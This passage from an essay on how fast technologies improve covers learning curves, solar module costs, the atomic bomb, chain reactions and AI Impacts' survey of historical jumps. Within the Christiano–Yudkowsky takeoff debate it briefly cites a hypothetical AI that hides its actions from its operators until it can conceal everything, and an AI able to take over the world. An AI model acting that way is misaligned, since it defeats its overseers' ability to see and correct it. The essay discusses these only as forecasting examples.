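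Suppose cost falls by 20 per cent with every doubling of n, which is roughly the rate for solar panels since the 1970s. Then 2^(−b) = 0.8, and b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51. The 1,024th, after ten doublings, costs about $10.70. To halve that cost, the maker has to raise total output to about 8,800 units.

A factory with constant yearly output therefore improves more and more slowly. In this example, its cost falls by 20 per cent in the second year but only 3 per cent in the eleventh. If output grows fast enough to double the cumulative total every three years, cost falls by about 7 per cent a year for as long as that growth lasts.

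The formula starts from the cost of a first working unit. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to fusion power, where factories might one day mass-produce magnets and other parts. Such a calculation can help estimate how much cheaper later plants would be than the first, but it can't predict when the first will work. The formula also doesn't specify whose output to count. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares versions of Wright's law in which solar power costs fall as installations grow worldwide or within each country.

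The name "learning curve" is slightly misleading, and Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to use it. Besides workers becoming more proficient, Wright mentioned fewer disruptive changes, longer use of each machine set-up, and tools that let less skilled people do the work.

Mishina looked for the cause in one of the classic cases, Boeing's production of the B-17 bomber in Seattle during the Second World War. The five bombers delivered in September 1941 took 142,837 hours of direct labour each, and those delivered in August 1944 took 15,316. On the fitted curve, labour per bomber falls by 27.9 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. Individual workers' experience can't explain this, because the skilled craftsmen joined the forces or became supervisors, and many of their replacements had been in a factory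 for only a year or two when the plant was at its most efficient. New equipment can't explain it either, since nearly all of it was in place by the end of 1942. Boeing had equipped the plant to build 75 bombers a month, but at the peak it delivered 362.

The building was full, so Boeing could make more bombers only by moving each one through faster. Managers divided the work into smaller subassemblies, which let more people work on the same aeroplane at once, and better procedures reduced the time spent reworking parts that did not fit. The average time a bomber spent in the plant fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to half a month in 1944. When production slowed at the end of 1944, labour hours per bomber rose again, although cumulative output was still growing. Mishina found that the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far predicted those hours better than cumulative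 output did. This evidence comes from one factory, and its conversion to another bomber makes the last months harder to interpret. Still, Boeing's staff seem to have found new methods because they were trying to scale up.

### How well the curves forecast

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from chemicals and beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. One formula was Wright's law. Another was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In a third, by Goddard, cost depends on the current year's output, as it would if economies of scale were the only cause of falling costs. The other three combined these or added a delay. For each technology, the researchers fitted each formula to the data before a past date and compared its forecasts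 with the later data.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's was close behind. Goddard's was worse at short range, which suggests some learning in addition to economies of scale, but the gap was small, so scale probably matters a good deal. A formula combining Wright's law with Moore's fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

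The near tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal proposed in 1979. If cost falls at a constant rate m and cumulative output grows at a constant rate g, then cost is also a power of cumulative output, with b = m/g. Output grew roughly exponentially in almost every one of the 62 cases, so the two laws made nearly the same predictions. Nobody can tell from such data whether production lowers cost, time does, or falling cost attracts more buyers. Wartime production gives a better test, because governments order weapons for reasons other than price. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites evidence that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the falling cost of military products in the Second World War.

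Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far to trust such forecasts. They collected 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly improving. In their model the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. They estimated the constant from the latest five yearly changes and made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. Two things go wrong in such a forecast: shocks accumulate, and the estimated trend is itself slightly off. With m yearly changes to learn from, the expected squared error τ years ahead is proportional to

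τ + τ²/m.

For m = 5 this gives 1.2 after one year and 100 after twenty, so the typical error becomes about nine times as large. The real errors grew at close to this rate but were larger throughout, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar module prices would keep falling by roughly 10 per cent a year, with about a 5 per cent chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

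These results support the view that progress is gradual, but the sample favours that view. Both teams used whatever data they could find, generally on products that people had been buying for a decade or more. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Both teams' records mostly begin after an invention works, so they contain nothing about how abruptly it first came to work, or about designs like Langley's that failed when enlarged.

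### What made solar modules cheaper

A smooth cost curve also doesn't show that an industry managed without new ideas, because dozens of improvements, each worth a few per cent and spread over decades, together look like a steady trend. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) lists 81 innovations that affected the cost of solar power systems after 1970. Some came from the semiconductor industry, such as the method of growing a large crystal by pulling a small one out of molten silicon. Others include wire saws that cut thinner wafers, and faster permits for installation. The exact number depends on what counts as a single innovation, but the cost curve alone doesn't reveal the variety of innovations behind it.

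An earlier study measured how much the different causes contributed. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, examined crystalline silicon modules, whose cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012 (all in 2015 dollars). They began with an equation for the cost, which in simplified form is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) ÷ (watts per module × share of production without faults).

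Plant costs are labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment wear. The model assumes these costs per module fall by about 17 per cent whenever the plant doubles in size.

Dividing the credit among the changes is difficult because their effects multiply. If one improvement halves the cost and another halves it again, the cost falls by 75 per cent, and the first seems to deserve credit for 50 percentage points and the second for 25. Reversing the order swaps the credit. Kavlak and colleagues avoid this problem by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. For each cost component, they multiply a kind of average over the period by the logarithm of the factor by which a variable changed that component. From 1980 to 2001, for example, the three averages add up to about $12.30 per watt, and efficiency (the share of sunlight that a module turns into electricity) rose from 8 to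 13 per cent. The natural logarithm of 13/8 is 0.486, so they attribute about $6 of the $25 fall, or 24 per cent, to efficiency.

They then assigned each variable to a broader cause. Research and development covers changes that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, mainly higher efficiency, larger wafers and less silicon per wafer. Economies of scale come from bigger plants and bulk purchases. Learning by doing means small improvements from routine production, to which they attribute the falling number of faulty products. They split the savings on other materials equally between research and scale. Adding up their figures gives these shares of the fall in cost:

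| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Economies of scale | 19% | 47% | 22% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other | 13% | 4% | 12% |

Scale had far more to contribute in the later years because a typical plant's annual output grew from 1 megawatt of modules in 1980 to 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012. The figures for the whole period mostly reflect the earlier years, since nearly nine tenths of the fall in dollars came before 2001. The proportional falls were closer, at sevenfold in the first period and nearly fourfold in the second. Weighting the periods by their proportional falls gives research a share of about 54 per cent and scale about 30.

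None of these percentages is very firm, because researchers have to decide how each cost behaves before they can measure what reduced it. When Kavlak and colleagues tried other plausible ways of assigning the variables, research always ranked first before 2001, but the order of research and scale after 2001 depended on the method. An earlier analysis by Gregory Nemet credited plant size with 46 per cent of the fall up to 2001, compared with 8 per cent in Kavlak's. Nemet's model treated all costs, including materials, as dependent on plant size, which probably explains much of the gap.

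The row for research covers improvements to a known design rather than breakthroughs, since all these modules were made of crystalline silicon and worked on the same principle. Much of this research depended on scale, because a growing market gave companies a reason to pay for it. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies which expanded the market caused about 60 per cent of the fall in cost, assuming companies did half of the research.

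### Where enlargement stops

The same geometry that makes large tanks cheaper for their volume can make large machines fail. A chemical reactor produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface, so doubling its dimensions doubles the heat that must pass through each square metre. Beyond some size it needs internal cooling, which is a different design. A pressurised tank needs walls that thicken in proportion to its diameter, so enlarging it no longer saves steel per unit of volume.

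Heat also stopped one kind of progress in chips. For decades engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistors, which kept the heat from each square millimetre roughly constant. By the mid-2000s they could not lower the voltage much further without the transistors leaking too much current, and processor speeds levelled off. Chip makers put several processors on each chip instead, and programmers had to learn to divide a program's work among them. Engineers kept shrinking transistors, but this required new transistor designs and a growing research effort.

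Some of the savings in solar modules are running out. By 2012, 95 per cent of production was free of faults, so eliminating faults entirely would have cut the cost by only 5 per cent more. In the 2018 model, a tenfold increase in plant size cuts plant costs by 46 per cent. But plant costs were only 35 per cent of the module's total cost in 2012, so the module would be about 16 per cent cheaper, and the next tenfold increase would save less. Efficiency also has a physical limit, about 29 per cent for an ordinary silicon cell, less than twice what modules achieved in 2012. Kavlak and colleagues recommend public research into other semiconductor materials in case silicon cannot be improved much further.

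As one part gets cheaper, the cost of the others matters more. According to MIT News, improvements in the "soft" side of solar power, such as designing systems and managing supplies, contributed only 10 to 15 per cent of the fall in the cost of solar energy systems. Soft costs now make up a growing share of the price, and cheaper modules do not reduce them.

Coal power has a limit that is harder to overcome, because plants have to buy fuel. Farmer and Lafond report that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend, and that fuel makes up about 40 per cent of the cost of the electricity. A typical plant turns around a third of the heat into electricity. Even if engineers could double that, they would only halve the fuel cost per unit of electricity, while the cost of solar modules, at its average rate of decline, halves in about seven and a half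 years.

### A new principle and a new path

Writers on innovation often draw a technology's progress as an S-curve, in which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as the design approaches its limits. On this view, further progress then requires a new principle, which starts its own S-curve. The S-curve is useful for describing chips whose speed has levelled off, but it is poor at forecasting. Singh and colleagues review several cases in which the levelling off did not last. Clayton Christensen found that progress levelled off at particular firms but not in the technology as a whole, and Rebecca Henderson found that the apparent limit of one method for printing circuits on chips was temporary. Over the long term, steady exponential improvement with random shocks fits the data better. A few years without improvement are therefore weak evidence that a principle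 has reached its limit.

The economist Giovanni Dosi proposed a more careful version in 1982. In his account, engineers in a field share a technological paradigm, an accepted way of solving a type of problem with particular materials and scientific principles. Ordinary progress follows a trajectory within that paradigm, as engineers find better compromises between factors such as cost, speed and weight. A new paradigm opens another trajectory. W. Brian Arthur based the distinction on the physical effect a technology uses. In a definition that Singh and colleagues quote, he wrote that a technology is "a means to fulfill a purpose, and it does this by exploiting some effect".

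The jet engine removed an old limit on propeller aircraft, but almost all the work of improving it came after its invention. A propeller loses efficiency as the tips of its blades approach the speed of sound, and a bigger piston engine doesn't solve this problem. A jet engine avoids it by getting its thrust from a stream of hot gas. The jet engines that Germany used in the Second World War lasted only 10 to 25 hours, and engineers then spent decades making jets more durable and fuel-efficient.

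Technologies also improve at very different rates. Singh and colleagues divided nearly all US patents into 1,757 fields, each with its own function and body of knowledge, and used citation patterns to estimate how fast each improves. The estimates run from 1.9 per cent a year for mechanical devices that treat skin to 229 per cent for a type of network software. Singh and colleagues inferred these rates from patents rather than measuring them directly, so individual figures deserve some caution, but rates measured directly from costs also vary widely. A technology based on a new principle can therefore overtake an older one by improving faster, even without a jump in performance when it first appears.

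Solar power followed this pattern. In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and its first practical use was on a satellite, where few other power sources would work. By 2013 the price was $0.82. Enlarging a coal plant would never have produced a solar cell, so Schumpeter's point about mail coaches and railways holds here. But enlarging an existing design achieves little only when the design does not yet work or has reached a limit. Silicon modules became about 2,330 times cheaper while still working on the same principle. Part of the drop came from larger factories and part from a long series of smaller ideas, many of which companies would have had no reason to pay for if the market had stayed small.

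## How a new principle can produce a sudden jump

A new principle needs some further feature to cause a sudden jump. Solar cells worked on a new principle, yet they took more than half a century to become cheap. The first atomic bombs also used a new principle, and they destroyed two cities less than seven years after it was discovered. A new principle may cause a jump if it draws on a far larger physical effect than the old designs did, or if it supplies the last missing part of a device whose other parts are of little use without it. It may also set off a feedback, a process whose output produces more of the same, that takes over once it passes a threshold.

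### A far larger effect

Every explosive before 1945 got its energy from rearranging the bonds between atoms, which can release only a limited amount of energy per kilogram. *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how quickly technologies advance, lists 3 megajoules per kilogram for gunpowder, 4.6 for TNT and 46 for jet fuel. Jet fuel's figure is higher partly because it takes its oxygen from the air. Nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, releases energy from the much stronger forces inside the nucleus. A kilogram of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits most readily, yields about 80 million megajoules, some 17 million times as much as TNT.

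With a ratio like that, even a badly engineered bomb can be powerful. The Hiroshima bomb weighed over four tonnes and contained 64 kilograms of uranium, of which less than one kilogram split before the explosion blew the rest apart. It still released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. AI Impacts concludes that even the worst nuclear weapon anyone could have made would have been far more powerful than any chemical one.

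Explosives are usually measured by the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of their own weight. Over about a thousand years, they had improved from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale. The Nagasaki bomb reached about 4,500, a jump that AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates to some 7,000 years of earlier progress. This comparison slightly understates the jump, because it counts the weight of the whole bomb but only the explosive filling of conventional weapons. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace 2015) puts the figure at 5 million by 1960. Fifteen years of improvement, including the invention of the hydrogen bomb, had multiplied it by another 1,100, about half the factor of the original jump.

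Nuclear weapons brought an enormous jump in explosive energy for a given weight, which mattered for bombs carried by aeroplane, but at first only a modest improvement in energy per dollar. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2015) put the cost of an early 200-kiloton weapon at about $25 million, or $125 per tonne of TNT equivalent. She found little or no immediate improvement on conventional explosives, though records of what those cost before the war are sparse. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* reaches a similar result for the wartime bombs, which cost about as much per death as firebombing when the development programme is included. By 1950, with more than a hundred in stock, nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper.

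### A feedback that passes a threshold

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium's. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had shown that each split releases two or three neutrons. These might split further nuclei, which would release more neutrons, and so on.

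Whether such a chain reaction keeps going depends on a number that physicists call k, the multiplication factor. Yudkowsky, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), defines it as the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. The rest escape or end up in atoms that do not split. If a reaction starts with N neutrons, then after n generations it has

N × kⁿ.

Starting with a million neutrons, 10,000 generations give the following results.

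| k | Neutrons after 10,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 45 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.001 | about 22 billion |

A difference of 0.2 per cent between the highest and lowest values of k changes the outcome by a factor of nearly 500 million.

Builders can raise k by making the pile larger, because nuclei split throughout its volume while neutrons escape only through its surface. Enrico Fermi's team built the Chicago pile layer by layer, and Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place, his assistants pulled out the last neutron-absorbing rod in short steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi had the rod pulled out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the count would keep climbing.

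The pile had a k of 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. Doubling at that k takes about 1,155 generations, so a generation lasted a tenth of a second on average. The average was that long because some neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, come out seconds late. Without these delayed neutrons, the pile would have doubled about once a second.

Fermi knew what was coming because a pile below the threshold already responds to its size. Uranium constantly emits a few stray neutrons. If S of them appear in each generation, the total settles at

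S × (1 + k + k² + …) = S ÷ (1 − k),

which is 10 times S when k is 0.9, 100 times S at 0.99 and 1,000 times S at 0.999. The inverse of the count shrinks steadily towards zero as k approaches 1, so physicists could plot it layer by layer and see where the line would end. A reader commenting on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* drew this lesson from the story. Someone without Fermi's theory would have seen no reason why layer 57 should differ from layer 56, while Fermi predicted the difference exactly. The pile was continuous in its inputs and abrupt in its results, and it also gave plenty of warning to people who measured the right thing.

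Fermi's pile was still a long way from a bomb, and its first run produced about half a watt. In a bomb, the late neutrons come too late to matter, and each generation has to take around a hundred-millionth of a second. With k near 2, about 80 generations are enough to split a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second. Ordinary uranium can't do this, because most of it is a heavier kind that absorbs too many neutrons. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, therefore built factories in Tennessee to separate uranium-235, and reactors in Washington State to make plutonium, another material that splits readily. The first of the large reactors, designed for 250 million watts, started up less than two years after Fermi's pile. The project tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

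Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and nuclear technology is about the nuclear pile, where a chain reaction became self-sustaining. Grace points out that this is unrelated to the jump in the power of explosives, though the two are easy to confuse. A material can release a lot of energy per kilogram without any feedback loop, and a chain reaction can become self-sustaining while producing only half a watt.

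Other factors also helped make the bomb's arrival abrupt. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. She adds that by the time scientists understood such a bomb was possible, it was apparently already well worth building on a huge scale. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, finds that the first version of a new technology is almost always very poor, and calls the first nuclear weapon the clearest exception he knows. He attributes this to the war. The engineers needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, and had very little material to spare, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. With more time, they would probably have started with a test device that was useless as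 a weapon. Its explosion would still have set a record, but it would have given the world some warning of the weapon.

### New principles that took effect slowly

The steam engine developed more slowly. Thomas Savery patented a pump in 1698 that condensed steam to create a vacuum, which drew water up a pipe. It burned a lot of coal and could not lift water very far. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 condensed the steam under a piston, so that atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. It turned less than 1 per cent of the coal's energy into work, and its main customers were coal mines, where fuel was very cheap. In 1765 James Watt realised that Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam on reheating a cylinder it had just cooled. He let the steam condense in a separate vessel, and his engines eventually needed as little as a quarter of the coal. The first public railway to use steam locomotives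 opened in 1825, 127 years after Savery's patent.

The transistor also began as a poor substitute for the technology it replaced, the vacuum tube. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Labs first used one, made from a solid crystal, to amplify a signal in December 1947. Early transistors were expensive, noisy and unreliable, and they sold first where small size and low power mattered more than price, as in hearing aids. Around 1960, Bell Labs engineers demonstrated the type used in today's chips, which was at first slower and less reliable than the transistors already on sale. Korzekwa observes that progress in computer hardware has stayed remarkably smooth through such changes in the underlying technology.

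One possible explanation for the contrast with the bomb is that its designers had the relevant theory before they built it, while the theory of steam engines came after the engines. Sadi Carnot didn't work out the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work until 1824, so Savery, Newcomen and Watt had to improve their engines mostly by experiment. The bomb's designers could calculate how it would perform before they built it, and they trusted their calculations enough to use the Hiroshima design without ever testing it at full power.

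The first atomic bombs were powerful because fission releases so much energy, even in a wasteful design. If theory had made them good, they should have come close to what physics allows, but the Hiroshima bomb split only 1.4 per cent of its uranium. By Carnot's formula, a steam engine that boils water at 100 degrees and condenses it at 30 can turn at most 19 per cent of the heat into work. Newcomen's engine managed perhaps a thirtieth of that, which is still about twice as close to its limit as the Hiroshima bomb was. The Nagasaki bomb did much better, splitting roughly a sixth of its plutonium, yet nuclear weapons still improved a thousandfold by 1960.

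Other inventions fit the explanation no better. Physicists had a quantum theory of solids more than a decade before the transistor. They had also worked out the principle of the laser before Theodore Maiman built one in 1960. The spot his laser made was too faint to photograph for publication. Korzekwa reports that the highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 until the laser appeared, then every six months for over fifteen years. The new principle led to much faster growth but hardly any initial jump. A sudden advance can also contradict the prevailing theory. For example, a ceramic discovered in 1987 conducted electricity without resistance at a temperature where physicists had thought this impossible.

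The best test is to compare different uses of the same principle. Fission produced a sudden jump in bombs because a bomber has to carry its weapon, so its crew badly wanted more energy per kilogram and could use every gain at once. Nuclear power stations use the same physics and get the same enormous energy per kilogram, but nuclear electricity spread gradually from the 1950s and took about forty years to reach a sixth of the world's supply. Weight matters little in a power station. Its owner cares about cost, and fission mostly replaces the coal, which is only part of that cost.

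Theory did matter in another way, because it persuaded a government to pay for the factories before anyone had a working device. Theory also helps an invention keep improving. The Nobel Prize (2025) background paper on the economic historian Joel Mokyr describes the interaction of science and technology as central to his account of how economic growth became sustained. His account is about why progress continued for two centuries, and it could be true even if the first versions of inventions were very weak.

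### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Christiano expects progress to be gradual because investors pursue large profits. If someone can raise a certain sum to build an AI that could take over the world, he argues, it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone else to raise half as much six months earlier. That money would have built an AI that could "merely radically transform the world" and earned enormous profits for six months. Investors who see such an opportunity will take it, so the slightly worse version gets built first and already has much of the value.

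The same reasoning applies to any technology with a threshold. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 metres per second than just under. If guns now reach 100 metres per second, makers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much per gun to reach 500. Bullet speed may then jump, but buyers' value for money doesn't. The wartime bombs roughly fit this pattern, with a huge gain per kilogram and little gain per dollar.

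The argument depends on people being able to see the reward and pay for progress towards it in stages. Neither was possible with fission before 1938. An army could have spent any amount on better explosives without getting even a poor atomic bomb, because nobody knew what to look for. Even after fission was discovered, half the money wouldn't have bought half the result, because too small a lump of uranium-235 doesn't explode at all.

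Yudkowsky argues that a nearly complete precursor need not have a large effect. A system with 19 of the 20 critical insights may have less than 95 per cent of the later system's ability. Even with 95 per cent of the ability, it might not have a similar share of the effect, because its surroundings may contain thresholds of their own. He gives the example of an AI that wants to act against its operators. It would wait if it could hide only 95 per cent of what it did, but act if it could hide everything, so a small increase in ability would completely change its behaviour.

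Finding a missing insight causes a sudden jump only if nothing cruder could already stand in for it. Suppose a device has 20 parts and its performance is the product of their qualities, each between 0 and 1. If 19 parts are perfect and one is absent, performance is zero, and adding the last part raises it sharply. AI Impacts gives the example of half a word processor, which is not a useful precursor to a whole one. But if every part exists in crude form, with a quality of 0.9, performance is already 0.12, and raising every part to 0.95 triples it to 0.36. Inventors are good at finding crude stand-ins. Henri Farman turned his aeroplane by skidding on the rudder, and Newcomen's steam engine used its cylinder as the condenser.

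The history of Bitcoin, one of Yudkowsky's examples, partly supports his argument. Wei Dai's 1998 "b-money" proposal contained many of the ideas behind Bitcoin but never went into use. But Bitcoin had hardly any effect at first. It began operating in January 2009, and its first well-known purchase came sixteen months later, when a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. Its large effect on finance took years of growth, which looks more like the early aeroplane than the bomb. The size of the jump also depends on the category chosen. As a cryptocurrency, Bitcoin had no working rival to overtake, but people had been sending money over the internet by other means since the 1990s. AI Impacts warns that the first item in any narrow category, such as a new brand of scooter, is an infinite jump by definition.

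The reactor is the better example of a small change with an abrupt result, but it is weaker evidence that large effects arrive without warning. Fermi predicted which layer would take the pile past the threshold, and when it did, the pile produced barely enough power to light a torch bulb.

Yudkowsky complains that gradualists take "before" to mean five years before, when it could mean five days. This is a fair objection to Christiano, because how much an earlier, worse version matters depends on how fast the technology is improving. When performance doubles every six months, as it did for lasers, a device three years older is only a sixty-fourth as good. When it doubles every 25 years, the older device is 92 per cent as good. A slightly worse version can exist in both cases, but when progress is fast it may have existed for only a few weeks.

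In the same conversation, Christiano raised what seems to be the deciding question, which is whether people build the first version of a technology before or after it would be "a really really big deal". People built the first versions of steam engines, transistors, aeroplanes and Bitcoin before that point, when they were worth little, and these technologies grew in importance as people improved them. The bomb was built after that point. Christiano expects AI to be like steam engines rather than the bomb, and Korzekwa's examples support him on which order is usual. But those examples are not a random sample, and Korzekwa gives even odds that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong.

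Part of the disagreement is about terminology. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls growth "continuous, but fast" when it follows a single accelerating curve but looks like an explosion on a longer timescale. A feedback loop in which AI improves AI could produce this kind of growth. AI Impacts says this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that people living through it might not notice the difference.

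It is less certain that a chain reaction describes such a feedback well. Uranium nuclei are all alike, so k stays nearly the same from one generation to the next. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that an AI improving itself would have to find a new improvement each time, so its growth would be less regular than a pile's. Suppose each improvement leads to another one 10 per cent larger, but this k of 1.1 falls by 2 per cent in every round as the easy ideas run out. The improvements grow by only about a third in five rounds and then begin to shrink. AI Impacts adds that feedbacks of this general kind are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, denying that general intelligence has any threshold of particular significance, which would leave nothing for the nuclear comparison to describe.

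## How often history shows sudden jumps, and what caused them

The atomic bomb shows that a technology can make a large, sudden advance, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts spent about five years searching the historical record for such jumps. They wanted a base rate, the share of past technologies that jumped, as a starting point for thinking about AI.

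According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering readers a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each suggestion it pursued, it looked for a measure with a usable history, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean of seeds in a day. It dropped many for lack of data, and about fifty remained unexamined or unfinished. Because AI Impacts was looking for jumps, its sample probably overrepresents them. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) therefore treats the resulting figures as "a loose upper bound".

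### From knots to years

To compare ships with superconductors, AI Impacts converts every jump into years of earlier progress:

years ahead = (new record − old record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the old record.

AI Impacts estimates that the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in June 1919, was about 351 years ahead of the previous trend in crossing speed. The fastest liners averaged about 11 knots in 1841, and the record had reached 26.1 knots by 1909, a gain of 0.22 knots a year. John Alcock and Arthur Brown averaged 106 knots in a converted bomber. At the liners' rate of progress, the extra 79.9 knots would have taken 361 years, and nearly ten years had already passed since the liner record.

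Where earlier progress looks exponential, the researchers instead divide the logarithm of the ratio of new to old by the earlier growth rate. They choose between the two curves by eye, and the choice can change the result greatly. An exponential curve through the same two liner records puts the flight only about 100 years ahead. Slow earlier progress also makes a jump look longer, which is partly why the atomic bomb comes out about 7,000 years ahead.

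The formula gives implausible results when records are sparse. It makes Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, mainly because his first voyage was slow and there are few other records for comparison. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that passed this test "robust", and Columbus's was not among them.

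In the 37 trends Grace reports on, ten events caused robust jumps of more than 100 years. Another five caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years: the iron warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 jet (1956), pellets shot into space in a rocket experiment (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009). A further 48 events beat the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the trends were too unclear for this to mean much. Grace warns that the data contain errors, though she would be surprised if corrections changed the list of ten by more than three entries.

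The project's main page lists 38 trends, of which 12, or 32 per cent, had at least one large robust jump. The average trend had a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump in any year, or about 5 per cent over fifty years. These jumps made up 14 per cent of all progress in the average trend. Some of the trends are near-duplicates, such as three versions of "tallest structure" and two measures of ship size. When the trends are grouped by subject, 9 of the 21 subjects, or 43 per cent, had a large robust jump, so even the upper bound depends on whether similar trends are counted separately.

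### Ten jumps and their causes

The table sorts the ten events by main cause. The grouping is not AI Impacts' own, and some events could go in a different group.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 | New principle |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | New principle |
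| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | about 8,500 | Larger build |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 | Larger build |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | about 1,300 | Larger build |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Larger build |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | about 130 | Larger build |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | about 2,100 | Threshold on another measure |
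| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Threshold on another measure |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | Threshold on another measure |

Apart from the bomb, only the jump in superconductors came mainly from a new principle, in this case a new class of materials. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only when it is very cold, and the highest temperature at which one worked had risen by only 0.41 degrees a year since 1911. In 1986 two physicists found that a ceramic superconducted at about 35 degrees above absolute zero. Using a ceramic was the new idea, and it won them a Nobel Prize, but it improved the record only modestly. The big jump came a year later, when a related ceramic reached 93 degrees.

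Five of the ten jumps came mostly from building something much bigger than anyone had before. The Pyramid of Djoser stood 62.5 metres high, when the previous record was about 13. Over the next century or so the Egyptians reached 146.5 metres, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Germany's Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, sent its shells about 42 kilometres up, two and a half times the earlier record. Grace suspects such a gun had been feasible for some time but nobody had wanted one. It fired a small shell, wore out its barrels quickly and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

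New ideas helped with some of these projects. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record for the longest span, to 3,500 feet, with an unusually thin deck. Its designer, Othmar Ammann, relied on an unconfirmed theory that the weight of a long deck would keep it steady. The second Atlantic cable was about twice as heavy as the first and carried a short message nearly 80 times as fast. Its makers had also learned from the first cable. According to Korzekwa, the first cable's engineers had disagreed about how signals travel along a very long wire and damaged the cable as a result.

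The remaining three jumps happened when a technology that was already improving crossed a threshold on some other measure. For example, short range kept early aeroplanes from setting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Grace points out that the Wright Flyer's top speed of 30 miles an hour roughly matched the record that liners would set in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But aeroplanes took sixteen years to develop a range of about 1,600 miles, and they kept getting faster during that time. The first nonstop crossing therefore added all those years of gains in speed to the record at once.

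For missiles, range and speed are linked. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it must start fast to land far away. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, Grace calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires a speed of about 7,000 knots. The fastest aeroplane to cross by 1945 averaged 288 knots. The first missile to cross was therefore bound to break that record by an enormous margin, and anyone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted it.

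The telegraph, the aeroplane and the rocket were all new ways of covering distance, so five of the ten jumps ultimately depended on a new principle. But telegraph lines had run on land for about twenty years before the first Atlantic cable, and Germany had launched a large rocket into the upper atmosphere fifteen years before the first intercontinental missile. In these cases everyone involved already knew the idea when the jump came, so watching for a secret discovery would not have helped a forecaster predict it.

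### The Great Eastern

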